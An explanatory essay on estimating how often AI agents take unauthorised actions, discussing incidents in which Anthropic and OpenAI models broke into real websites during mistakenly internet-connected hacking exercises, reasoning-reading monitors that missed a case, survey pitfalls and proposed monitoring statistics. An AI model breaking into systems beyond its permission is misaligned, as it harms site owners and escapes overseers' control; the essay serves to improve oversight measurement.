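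The last figure is the least useful, because it includes huge numbers of runs in which a break-in was impossible or the task had nothing to do with hacking. One job can also produce several transcripts if the agent uses subagents. The middle figure is somewhat better, but a web address can appear in a transcript even if the agent was never online.

The right denominator for these incidents is the number of hacking exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. All four came from exercises built by the same testing partner, so that number could be small. If there were 1,000 such runs, the rate would be 0.7%, nearly 10,000 times the middle figure.

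OpenAI's models had a similar accident in exercises run by Irregular, the company that had also built Anthropic's exercises. According to OpenAI, a fictional target shared its name with a real website, the test was mistakenly connected to the internet, and a model broke into the real site. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs took place, so the case can be counted as an incident but can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. Models from two companies made much the same mistake, which suggests that the setup caused part of the problem.

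Anthropic's first search missed an entire set of transcripts. The second found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence that it catches most incidents. By the same reasoning as the zero-event bound, a search that catches only 47% of incidents could also have found all four. Anthropic could therefore have missed about as many incidents as it found, and perhaps more if the unknown ones were harder to recognise.

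The reviewer's judgement may also be a weak point. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The wide search did find that incident, but any reviewer that relies on an agent's account of its surroundings is likely to miss cases in which the agent is mistaken about them. A reviewer that checks where the network traffic went would be harder to mislead.

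Both companies searched only tests, training and internal work, so neither search measured how often customers' agents take unauthorised actions. Customers' agents have more safeguards and mostly do easier jobs, which should lower the rate, but they have access to real inboxes, databases and bank accounts far more often than agents in tests do.

### Why surveys of companies measure something else

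A survey might ask companies whether an AI agent has ever caused them a security incident. The percentage that say yes is a poor guide to the percentage of runs that cause an incident. Suppose an agent causes an incident once in every 100,000 runs. A company with 1,000 runs would have a 1% chance of at least one incident, while a company with 100,000 runs would have a 63% chance. If every company in the survey were the larger kind, about 63% would say yes, even though 99.999% of runs had caused no incident.

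The share of respondents who say yes can therefore rise every year even as agents become more reliable, because companies use them more. It can also rise because the question covers a longer period. Asking whether respondents have ever had an incident will get more yes answers than asking about last month.

Companies also have to notice an incident before they can report it, and each respondent decides what counts. One might count a badly worded email sent by an agent, while another might count only stolen data. A security manager who has just dealt with an incident involving an agent also has more reason to fill in a survey about agents than one who has never thought about them. A survey can show how many companies believe they have had an incident and how they responded. Estimating a rate would also require data on how many runs the companies' agents made and how the companies checked those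 runs.

### The data that would give a usable rate

OpenAI could measure the rate among its customers. It now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever someone outside the company uses Astra with tools, so it should have the numbers of flags and runs. A useful report would separate the runs by type of work and by what the agent could access, because an agent that can only suggest changes to code doesn't belong in the same denominator as one that can delete a live database. Researchers are beginning to describe this variety. AISI has analysed 177,000 agent tools to learn what people use agents for, though the number of tools doesn't measure how often people run them.

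The developer would also have to measure what its monitor misses. Suppose it publishes results from one million runs by coding agents with access to live data. The monitor flags 600 runs, and human reviewers confirm that the agent took an unauthorised action in 400 of them. The developer also plants 200 staged cases, of which the monitor catches 160, or 80%. If it catches real cases equally well, the true number is about 500, or one in 2,000 runs.

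Staged cases cover only the kinds of misbehaviour someone thought to stage. To look for other kinds, people could read a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed. But if they read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, the upper bound on the rate of missed cases would be about 0.1%, so there could still be about 1,000 in the full million. Lowering that to about 100 would require reading 30,000 clean runs. Reading more of the runs with broad permissions or long hours of unattended work would take less reading overall, as long as the developer published how it chose them.

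When runs influenced one another, the report should give the number of separate causes as well as the number of confirmed cases. If 300 of the 400 confirmed cases came from agents that read the same bad note in a shared folder, those 300 cases share one cause. The total of 400 better shows how many users had trouble, but the number of separate causes is more useful for judging whether it will happen again.

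Somebody other than the developer should check the result. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. A similar arrangement for ordinary use would let outsiders read a sample of the runs the monitor had cleared and judge whether the agent had permission for what it did.
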